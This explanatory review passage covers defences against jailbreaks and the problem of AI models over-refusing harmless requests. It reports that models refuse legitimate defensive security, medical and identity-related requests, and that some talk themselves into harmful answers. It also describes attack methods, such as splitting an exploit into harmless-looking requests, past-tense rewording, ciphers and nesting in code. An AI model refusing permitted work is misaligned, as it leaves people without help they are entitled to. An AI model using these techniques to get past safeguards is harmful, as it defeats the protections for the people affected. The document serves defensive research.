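Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The reduction also addressed a commercial problem. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Fable 5.1 also blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Claude Opus 5, which is less capable and has a narrower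 margin.

The filter seems to be as strong as before. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the model, is told when the filter has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Fewer blocks with similar resistance would normally mean that the filter had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the policy also changed, and some searches for flaws that the filter was right to block in July are permitted in September. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two effects.

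The new rules also permit much of what Amazon reported in June. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, submitted one case in which Fable 5.1 identified and patched a flaw, and Anthropic ruled that this was allowed. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got the model to identify known flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which was also allowed. Anthropic's policy on this kind of request is now close to Moussouris's position.

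Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten other cases, its testers split an attack into requests that were individually defensive or educational, and in four of these they produced an exploit by also using a weaker model. Lowering the threshold would be a poor response, because stopping these attacks would mean blocking fixes, tests and explanations that defenders ask for every day.

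### What the cyber filter costs on other work

A cyber filter can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with security. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are identical apart from their safeguards, so comparing them is an unusually clean way to measure this effect. Anthropic ran both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 command-line tasks and emphasises fields such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap of 5.1 points equals about three of the 66 tasks, or a twelfth of the Mythos score.

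The standard error on each score is between 1.6 and 2 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty. The previous pair differed in the same direction, with 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes a footnote from Anthropic's launch page that attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". This supports blaming the cyber filter, but it also suggests that the filter Anthropic actually released costs less than 5.1 points. paddo adds that none of the tasks involves cybersecurity. Anthropic lists only the fields that the benchmark emphasises, so a few tasks may come closer to security than the list implies.

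The number of interventions is a poor measure of lost performance. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials in Anthropic's June tests fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, yet Fable 5 trailed Mythos 5 only slightly on most coding benchmarks. Opus 4.8 could presumably finish many of those tasks, and Mythos 5 would have failed some anyway.

The measured loss also depends on how a developer scores interrupted tasks. According to paddo, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 zero for such tasks on two other benchmarks, one for operating a computer and one for automating office work. Those scores exaggerate the loss for ordinary users, who would get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

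## Training the model to resist a category of attack

A jailbreak that gets past a filter reaches a model that is as easy to jailbreak as it was without the filter, so the developer can also train the model itself. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights to make those refusals more likely. Preference training instead teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer can train them to consider the rules in that reasoning.

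All of these methods train the model on examples, and no set of examples contains every form of an attack, so their value depends on how well the model refuses attacks that differ from the ones in training.

### Examples of the attack itself

The most direct fix is to add refusals of the attack to the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo for requests reworded in the past tense, and cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 0%. They trained on 50 harmful requests and tested on 50 others, so the model had learned to refuse the rewording across subjects. However, it also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%, even though refusals made up only 5% of the training data. When they lowered that share to 2%, the model refused only 6% of the borderline requests, but the attack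 still worked on 24% of the harmful ones.

Training did less against many-example attacks. Schaeffer, a co-author of a 2024 study of these attacks, reports that attackers needed more examples of compliance after fine-tuning, but success still grew with the number of examples according to the same law, so an attacker with enough room in the prompt could still get through. Changing the prompt before the model read it worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that fine-tuning and cleaning the input each helped somewhat, and that combining them helped much more, while the model kept its normal performance.

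Training probably affects the two attacks differently because a model can learn to recognize and refuse a rewording, while many-example attacks exploit the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Developers want to keep that ability because ordinary users rely on it.

### Stopping partway through a harmful answer

Ordinary refusal data also leaves models open to several categories of attack, because the refusal nearly always comes in the first few words of the answer. The model learns to refuse there and hardly anywhere else. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, sent 800 attack prompts to Llama 3 70B Instruct. It refused 441 times within the first five tokens and only twice after that.

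This causes two problems. The model has to decide whether to refuse before it has written anything, when a disguised request may still look harmless, and once it starts to comply, it rarely stops. Nesting attacks exploit both problems, because the harmful part may appear only when the model is well into completing a program or document.

Yuan and colleagues propose Decoupled Refusal Training, which teaches the model to refuse at any point in an answer. Each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, and the method uses them for two objectives.

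One objective uses partial harmful answers. The developer places the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point, in front of the refusal, and trains the model to give the refusal from there. The other objective covers every position in the harmful answer. At each token, it trains the model to make "sorry" the next word. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore gives 200 chances to practise the switch to refusing, while a partial answer gives one. Training minimises the sum of the two:

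L = −log P(r | q, h₁…hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h₁…hₜ₋₁)

Here q is the request, r is the refusal, h₁…hₖ are the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to the text before the bar. The harmful answer appears only as context, so training never rewards the model for writing it.

Yuan and colleagues used 3,000 harmful requests from a general collection, along with 60,000 ordinary examples to keep the model helpful. They then tested six attacks on versions of Llama 3 70B that they had trained with each objective alone and with both. The figures are attack success rates:

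| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | Partial answers only | Every position only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nesting in code (CodeAttack) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Automated refinement (PAIR) | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Prompts shared online (JailbreakChat) | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Cipher (SelfCipher) | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Text completion (CompletingAttack) | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
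| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

Training on partial answers helped a great deal against text completion, where the attack gets the model to continue a passage as if it were not in a conversation. It did not help against nesting in code, which looks much less like the training data. Most of the improvement against nesting in code came from training the model to make the switch at every position.

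The model might also have improved simply because it had read harmful answers during training. To check this, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the same refusals and harmful answers using direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. This reduced the success of most of the attacks, especially the cipher, but had no effect on nesting in code. Preference training compares whole answers, so the model learns which of two to give but gets no practice at abandoning a bad one halfway.

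Decoupled Refusal Training also worked on models from another family and on Llama 3 70B Instruct, which already had extensive safety training. Average attack success on Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from 34.9% to 2.2%. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general ability dropped by about three points, more than on models without earlier safety training.

A model that refuses late in a response could already have given dangerous information. Yuan and colleagues found that the model almost always refused before giving any harmful steps. Although the training data was in English, the model also stayed safe when asked plain harmful questions in French, Spanish, German and Chinese. All four are widely used, so the result may not extend to the rare languages that attackers favour.

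The main drawback was over-refusal. The model refused 64.0% of requests in a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training. Adding 200 borderline examples reduced this to 18.0% but raised average attack success from 8.8% to 13.2%. Yuan and colleagues tested only single prompts. The ability to stop midway through an answer might help less against gradual escalation, which spreads an attack over several answers that may each look harmless throughout.

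### Training on written rules

In the methods so far, the model never sees the rules it is supposed to follow. People or other models use the rules to choose the right answers, and the model has to work out the principle from those answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains the model on the text of the rules. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which reason before answering. The procedure has four steps:

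1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model a set of prompts together with the relevant rules, and records the model's reasoning and answers. A scoring model that can read the rules helps to filter out poor examples.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. The recorded reasoning still refers to the rules, so the model learns to recall them unprompted.
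4. It lets the model practise on further prompts, and the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

The model generates the training examples itself, so nobody has to write refusals by hand. When a user sends a prompt, the model can recall the rules that apply without having the whole policy in its context.

OpenAI illustrates this with an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, flags an apparent attempt to trick it, goes through the policy on illegal behaviour and refuses. The method may therefore help with what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. A model that decodes a request before deciding how to respond can apply its training on plain requests, so the developer doesn't need example refusals in every code.

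OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On public tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. This is a strong result because most fixes improve one of these and worsen the other. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rules, because o1 also differed from the other models in its ability to reason.

The early o1 models were still vulnerable to simple rewording. With up to 20 attempts per request, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got o1-preview to give harmful answers to 78% of requests, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. When a second model judged the answers, the o1-preview figure was 50%, and many of the answers were too general to be much use to an attacker. In the successful attacks, o1-preview's reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, followed by a reason to treat it as acceptable.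 More training on how to spot disguises might not have helped in those cases, because the model had already identified the danger.

OpenAI later found a different weakness in o3, a successor to o1. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives an example in which o3 refused a plainly malicious prompt but fully answered a dual-use prompt asking for the same information. The model relied too heavily on the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can easily fake.

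OpenAI kept the first part of the procedure but changed the decision it teaches, so the model no longer chooses only between complying and refusing. It can answer harmless requests in full and restricted ones with general guidance that leaves out operational detail. It still refuses outright when the rules prohibit the content altogether. An attacker who successfully poses as a professional should then get less from the model, but so would a real professional with the same question.

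Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried to pass this kind of reasoning on to six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained these models on examples written by seven reasoning models of different sizes, some smaller than the students they taught. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not always produce safer students. The most capable student lost about half its performance on general tests after training on examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

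The students learned to reason about safety but applied it unreliably. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that a student that gave an unsafe answer once would often give safe answers in more than half of its attempts. They traced the unsafe answers to the model as it was before safety training. For each answer, they compared the internal states of the trained and original models at the last token:

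s = (f · b) / (|f| × |b|)

Here f is the list of numbers representing the trained model's state, and b is the corresponding list for the original model. The score s is higher when f and b point in more similar directions. Unsafe answers tended to have higher scores, which suggests that the original behaviour remained after training and sometimes determined the answer.

Choosing the lowest-scoring of eight answers cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, which would lower a 40% success rate to between 26% and 29%. However, the model has to write eight answers to give one, and its performance fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a knowledge test. These findings may not apply to OpenAI's models, which learned from their own reasoning and are probably much larger.

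Later training can also accidentally weaken a model's safety reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that models trained further on harmless mathematics or programming problems sometimes justified answering harmful requests in their reasoning, for example by assuming that the user had good intentions.

### Whether a category needs its own examples

Yuan and colleagues reduced the success of six kinds of attack without training on examples of each. If this works generally, a developer might not need to collect new jailbreaks. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by changing only which harmful prompts they used in training.

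AttentionSwitch leaves the model's own weights alone. It adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The method selects a fifth of the heads and multiplies each one's output by a factor:

α = exp(log 5 × tanh(q · w / √d + b))

Here q is a list of d numbers that the head computes for the current token, and the method learns w and b for each head. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between 0.2 and 5, so the method can reduce a head's output to a fifth or increase it fivefold, depending on the prompt. It simultaneously learns which heads to adjust and how strongly, and adjusts them only while the model reads the prompt.

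Obidov and colleagues trained it on just 30 examples. Half were harmful prompts with refusals in the model's own style, and half were harmless prompts with the model's usual answers. They tried plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG (requests with a string of text that a program has optimised to defeat the model), then an equal mix of all three. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model rejected, averaged over five open models:

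| Harmful prompts in training | All nine test sets | Hand-written jailbreaks | Optimised text (GCG) | Automated refinement (PAIR) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 71.2% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 99.1% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 98.5% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Optimised text only | 97.2% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
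| Equal mix | 96.6% | 88.7% | 97.6% | 92.3% | 97.7% |

Training on plain requests worked almost as well as training on the mix, at 96.44% against 96.58%. This would make sense if disguises mainly weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, as Chowdhury and colleagues found for role play. If training on plain requests strengthens that link, it should help against many disguises.

Training on examples from the category still helped. After training on hand-written jailbreaks, the model let only 1.1% of them through, compared with 5.6% after training on plain requests. It also rejected more PAIR attacks, which were not in the training data, but answered a slightly smaller share of harmless requests. The mix did worst on hand-written jailbreaks, perhaps because it contained only five of them. With so few examples, the choice of prompts may matter a lot.

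The overall average may also make plain requests look more useful than they are. Six of the nine test sets add machine-optimised text to a harmful request, and a seventh contains only plain requests. Only the hand-written and PAIR attacks change how the request is framed. There is no separate set for ciphers, translation or gradual escalation, which hide more of the request. A model that refuses plain requests may still answer reworded ones. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused all the plain requests but answered 74% of them after rewording.

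AttentionSwitch reduced the models' helpfulness much less than ordinary fine-tuning did. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned the same five models on the same 30 mixed examples, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of harmless requests. Using 120 examples hardly changed this. A developer would normally use far more harmless data, as Yuan and colleagues did, so the comparison mostly shows the risk of fine-tuning on a handful of refusals. That risk matters because a developer may have only a few examples when a new attack appears.

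These results come from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and attacks that were mostly prepared in advance. Models trained on plain requests rejected about 95% of the prepared GCG and PAIR attacks. When Obidov and colleagues ran both attacks again on these models, letting them adapt to the defence, the average rejection rate fell to 85.2%.

### Unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model not to share harmful knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, so that a jailbreak cannot elicit it. A typical method changes the weights to make harmful answers less likely, while further training on ordinary text preserves the model's other abilities.

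Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, investigated why jailbreaks still work on models after this treatment. They compared the weights most active during successful jailbreaks with those most active during plain harmful requests. In the middle layers, the two sets hardly overlapped. Earlier methods had mainly altered the weights that plain requests use, so jailbreaks could still produce harmful answers through other weights.

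JPU, short for Jailbreak Path Unlearning, looks for these other routes and changes them. It starts with a collection of 200 jailbreak templates and strategies and repeats three steps:

1. It tests a batch of the attacks on the current model, keeps those that the model does not reliably refuse, and makes new variants of them.
2. It starts from the word "Sure", a common opening for a compliant answer, and works backwards to find the connections that contribute most to it. It leaves out connections that matter for ordinary tasks and selects about 5% of the total.
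3. It adjusts the selected connections so that the model refuses the attacks and its internal state moves closer to the state it has when behaving safely. Training on ordinary text limits the damage to other abilities.

Each round therefore trains on attacks that still work against the latest version of the model. Wang and colleagues tested the result on a collection of 70,000 jailbreak prompts made with six methods, and on a standard set of harmless requests that sound harmful:

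| Model | Attack success before | After the best earlier unlearning method | After JPU | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after JPU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.4% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

JPU reduced both attack success and over-refusal, which few training methods do. But the improvement was much smaller on the newer model, where about three quarters of the attacks that had worked before still worked. The earlier method did slightly better on one test of evolved prompts.

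Wang and colleagues also compared JPU with a version trained on a fixed set of attacks. The fixed version did consistently worse, even when its set covered all the attack types that the full method used. With this method, examples of a category help, but the developer has to keep replacing them as the model learns to refuse the old ones. AttentionSwitch's results with plain requests suggest otherwise, but the two studies used different methods and different attacks. JPU's harder test included attacks that nest or encode the request, and training on plain examples would be least likely to help against those.

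Despite the name, JPU may not remove much knowledge. Its training rewards refusals, and the tests measure how often jailbreaks succeed. A model could pass these tests and still contain the information, which a new kind of attack might then extract.

### Consistency training on a commercial model

Google DeepMind tested a related idea on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained the model to ignore irrelevant additions to a prompt. They used its own response to the plain prompt as the training target for the version with the additions. If the model refuses a plain harmful request, it learns to refuse the disguised one too.

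Stored refusals go out of date as the model improves and its rules change, so a developer who trains a new model on them may teach it an old policy or make it less capable. Consistency training avoids this problem because the developer can generate fresh targets from the current model each time.

Irpan and colleagues tested two ways of training a model to treat a prompt the same with and without irrelevant additions. One trained it to give the same response to both prompts, and the other trained it to have similar internal activations. Both made the model less susceptible to the additions, but training on responses reduced jailbreaks more. This is a reason to compare methods that change a model's internal workings with simpler training on its answers, even if the internal methods seem more thorough.

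Consistency training still requires the developer to choose which additions the model should ignore. It also copies the model's mistakes, so a model that answers a plain request it should refuse learns to answer the disguised version too.

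## Preventing refusals of harmless requests after training

Training a model to refuse one category of attack can also teach it to refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack. Decoupled Refusal Training and the past-tense training of GPT-3.5 Turbo both had this side effect. Some earlier defences for Llama 2 were worse, with over-refusal rates as high as 100% (Panda, Nizar and Wick, 2024, *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*). To reduce over-refusal without losing the protection, a developer needs to know which features of a prompt trigger refusals.

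### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace over-refusal to "refusal triggers", the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. One example prompt asks for help making a testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, including the polite request for help, the video and the product endorsement. The model may then refuse a request for help with an honest advertisement.

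To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally and securely. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it, then made three more versions of each trigger, each less similar to the original than the last.

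Next, they trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refuses anything, on harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with ordinary answers. A weight α sets the balance between the two:

L = α × (error on refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless answers)

Before training, the Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training with α at 0.2, which gives most of the weight to harmless answers, it refused 71.4% of the triggers and 45.4% of the least similar versions. Llama 2, trained with a related method, refused 66.9% and 31.7% respectively. Both models refused less often when the prompts were less similar to the training data, as the explanation predicts. With α at 1, the Llama 3 model refused 96.4% of the least similar versions. It had learned to refuse nearly everything, so that run provides little evidence about triggers.

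Xue and colleagues also compared internal states and found that the ordinary user questions the trained Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is only a correlation, and changing the harmless training data gives a more direct test.

### Matched harmless examples

Developers often add general harmless prompts to the training data to limit over-refusal. Xue and colleagues argue that such prompts are too unlike the harmful ones to help much. A model that practises answering questions about cooking still sees videos and endorsements only alongside refusals. They therefore trained the model to answer the triggers themselves. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions:

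| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before training | Refusals plus general examples | Refusals plus matched examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| User questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
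| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in the same format. Before training, the model answered 80 of the harmful requests and refused 10 of the harmless ones, for a total of 90 mistakes. After training on refusals and general examples, it answered none of the harmful requests but refused 96 of the harmless ones, which raised the total to 96. A developer who looked only at the harmful requests would report a complete success. With matched examples, the model answered 3 harmful requests and refused 56 harmless ones, for a total of 59 mistakes.

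Those harmful requests were plain ones, but Xue and colleagues also tested Llama 2 against a jailbreak that supplies the opening of the model's answer. On one set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate fell from 62.4% to 3.3% after training with general examples and to 5.8% with matched ones. The model refused 33.3% of ordinary user questions after training with general examples and 12.2% with matched ones. The difference in protection was larger when the researchers trained the Llama 3 model with rewards instead of sample answers. That model answered 25.3% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench after training with matched examples and 8.2% with general ones.

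The similarity of the harmless examples seems to matter. When Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers with less similar versions of the same prompts, refusals of user questions rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to about 4%, so the looser match made the model more cautious overall.

The size of the improvement is less certain. A model that still refuses 96% of school mathematics problems after training on 22,000 ordinary examples over-refuses far more than any commercial model, so most developers have less to gain. Even with matched examples, over-refusal usually ended well above its starting level. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses answers that avoid the question in other words.

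### Measuring over-refusal

The most common tests use harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first test set made for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, along with unsafe prompts of similar structure. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 automatically generated prompts and includes a smaller set that is difficult even for strong models.

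Dang, Zhang and colleagues (*TERM*, November 2026) used XSTest to check a new jailbreak defence. They also plotted how Llama 3.1 8B represents different prompts internally, and some jailbreaks overlapped with harmless prompts from XSTest. The overlap may be smaller than it looks because the plots compress the model's states into three dimensions, but it illustrates why a change aimed at one group of prompts can affect the other.

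The OR-Bench paper tested 32 models and found that safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no relationship between safety and over-refusal across 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while the figures for Airavata 7B were 40.7% and 11.7%. This shows that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety, but the models differ in much more than the amount of refusal training, so a trade-off could still exist within each model.

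Test sets like these contain only difficult cases, so refusal rates on them are much higher than users would normally see. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, 4.2% on XSTest and 2.8% on a set of neutral prompts based on Wikipedia. A developer also needs a random sample of real conversations to estimate how often ordinary users get a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against reading its safety scores as rates for ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test from conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

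Neither kind of test is designed to show whether a fix has taught the model to refuse harmless requests because they use a jailbreak technique. To test this, the developer should ask for ordinary fiction after training against role-play attacks, such as a scene in which a burglar argues with his partner, and ask the model to decode a harmless message after training against ciphers. The same requests without the fiction or cipher serve as a baseline. If the model refuses 1% of the plain requests and 9% of the disguised ones (invented figures), the disguise accounts for eight percentage points. Running both versions before and after training shows how much of that difference is due to the fix.

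Weidener and colleagues apply the same idea to subject matter. Their benchmark has 47 groups of three prompts, each asking for the same protein-design task on a different target. One target is a human protein, another comes from a dangerous pathogen, and the third is a toxin or comes from an organism under special controls. They score a model by subtracting its refusal rate on the first kind from its rate on the third:

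J = (share of dual-use prompts refused) − (share of benign prompts refused)

A model that refuses everything or nothing has a J of 0. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates, including blocks by filters, ranged from almost zero to about 95%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. A high J isn't always desirable, because the dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research, and some scientists would want them answered.

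### Why averages can hide a problem

A model can refuse few ordinary requests overall but many from one profession. Suppose that 1% of requests come from security staff, and that the model refuses 20% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall refusal rate is about 0.3%, but a security analyst who sends ten requests a day would get two refusals a day on average.

Fable 5 shows how large the gap can be, although filters probably caused most of its refusals. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 in general areas of its usage policy. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score on one company's test suite only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but cut its score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18% to 55.56%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues,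 2026) found that the model declined 17.4% of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam, and 1,115 of 1,122 cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis.

For refusals by the models themselves, the best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The prompts were all legitimate, but three older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 12.2% of them. The rate depended heavily on the task:

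| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---:|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0.0% |

Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic answers as refusals, so the rate of outright refusals was lower. Newer models may also do better.

The students sometimes explained that they were on the defending team or taking part in an authorised competition. The models refused 21.8% of those prompts, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't account for the whole difference. False claims of special privileges are a familiar jailbreak technique, and the models may have learned to treat honest claims the same way.

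The meaning of the whole prompt predicted refusals better than alarming words did. The models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.7 times as often as others, but a classifier that used only such words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance. A classifier that used the whole prompt's meaning ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 83% of the time. This fits the refusal-trigger account, in which a model learns from whole situations as well as single phrases. It also means that a developer can't fix the problem by removing a few alarming words from the training data.

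Over-refusal can also affect some groups of people more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average on the same test. In one case, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish. A developer therefore needs to measure refusal rates separately for the professions and groups that a fix is most likely to affect.

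### Fewer refusal examples

An easier fix is to put less emphasis on refusals in the training data. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiments, this reduced over-refusal but let some attacks through again. Xue and colleagues lowered α for a similar purpose. Going from 1 to 0.2 reduced refusals of the triggers only from 100% to 71.4%. Refusals of less similar prompts fell further. They don't report how the change affected attacks, but the figures suggest that cutting back on refusals helps least with the harmless requests closest to harmful ones, where matched examples are more useful.

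A developer can also choose which refusals to remove. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted more than 8,600 refusals from public training data into 16 categories and trained classifiers to do the same for larger collections. The categories separate refusals based on rules from those based on inability, such as when a model lacks the information it needs. A developer could use such labels to remove refusals that reflect an old rule and keep those that protect against a current attack.

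Some methods reduce over-refusal without retraining the model. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, noticed that when a model over-refuses, words that would begin a helpful answer are still among its likely next words. Their method compares the model's word probabilities with and without an extremely strict safety instruction to find the words that lead towards refusal. It then makes those words more or less likely, depending on the prompt. On average, this reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. The gain is modest, but there is hardly any loss of safety, and the method works on models the developer can't afford to retrain.

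Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests related to cyberattacks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses harmless requests more often. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, kept its high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, according to Anthropic. The company doesn't say which training changes made the difference.

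### Safe completions

All of these repairs are meant to draw the line between answering and refusing more accurately. OpenAI's safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, instead let the model give limited help with borderline requests. OpenAI changed its policy accordingly, from asking whether the user seemed to want instructions for wrongdoing to asking whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can describe common methods of car theft in general terms but can't give working instructions. If the user states a plan to hurt someone, it refuses to give even general information.

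As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains, the reward used in training multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the response is, and s is how well it follows the safety rules. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. These invented scores show how four responses to the same dual-use question might compare:

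| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| One-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The overview gets a much higher reward than the refusal, so training encourages the model to help where it can. But the response in the last row gets a slightly higher reward than the overview. Because the scores are multiplied, a minor violation can increase the reward if the extra detail is useful enough. To prevent this, the developer has to make s fall steeply for even a minor violation.

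OpenAI tested the method by comparing two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored on average more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, while the gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small.

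Most of the improvement came from more informative responses to harmful requests, and much less from better answers to harmless ones. The results are average helpfulness scores, so they don't show how many harmless requests the model stopped refusing.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grading. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model 30%; the rest were ties. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's rules, so their verdicts are a useful check on the automatic grader, which was given them.

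GPT-5 was also safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. OpenAI had trained o3 to refuse, but the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. In the controlled version of that test, safe completions left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

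OpenAI still uses the approach. Its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra shows that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and helps more with legitimate ones. OpenAI ran these tests without filters, so they measure the model itself.

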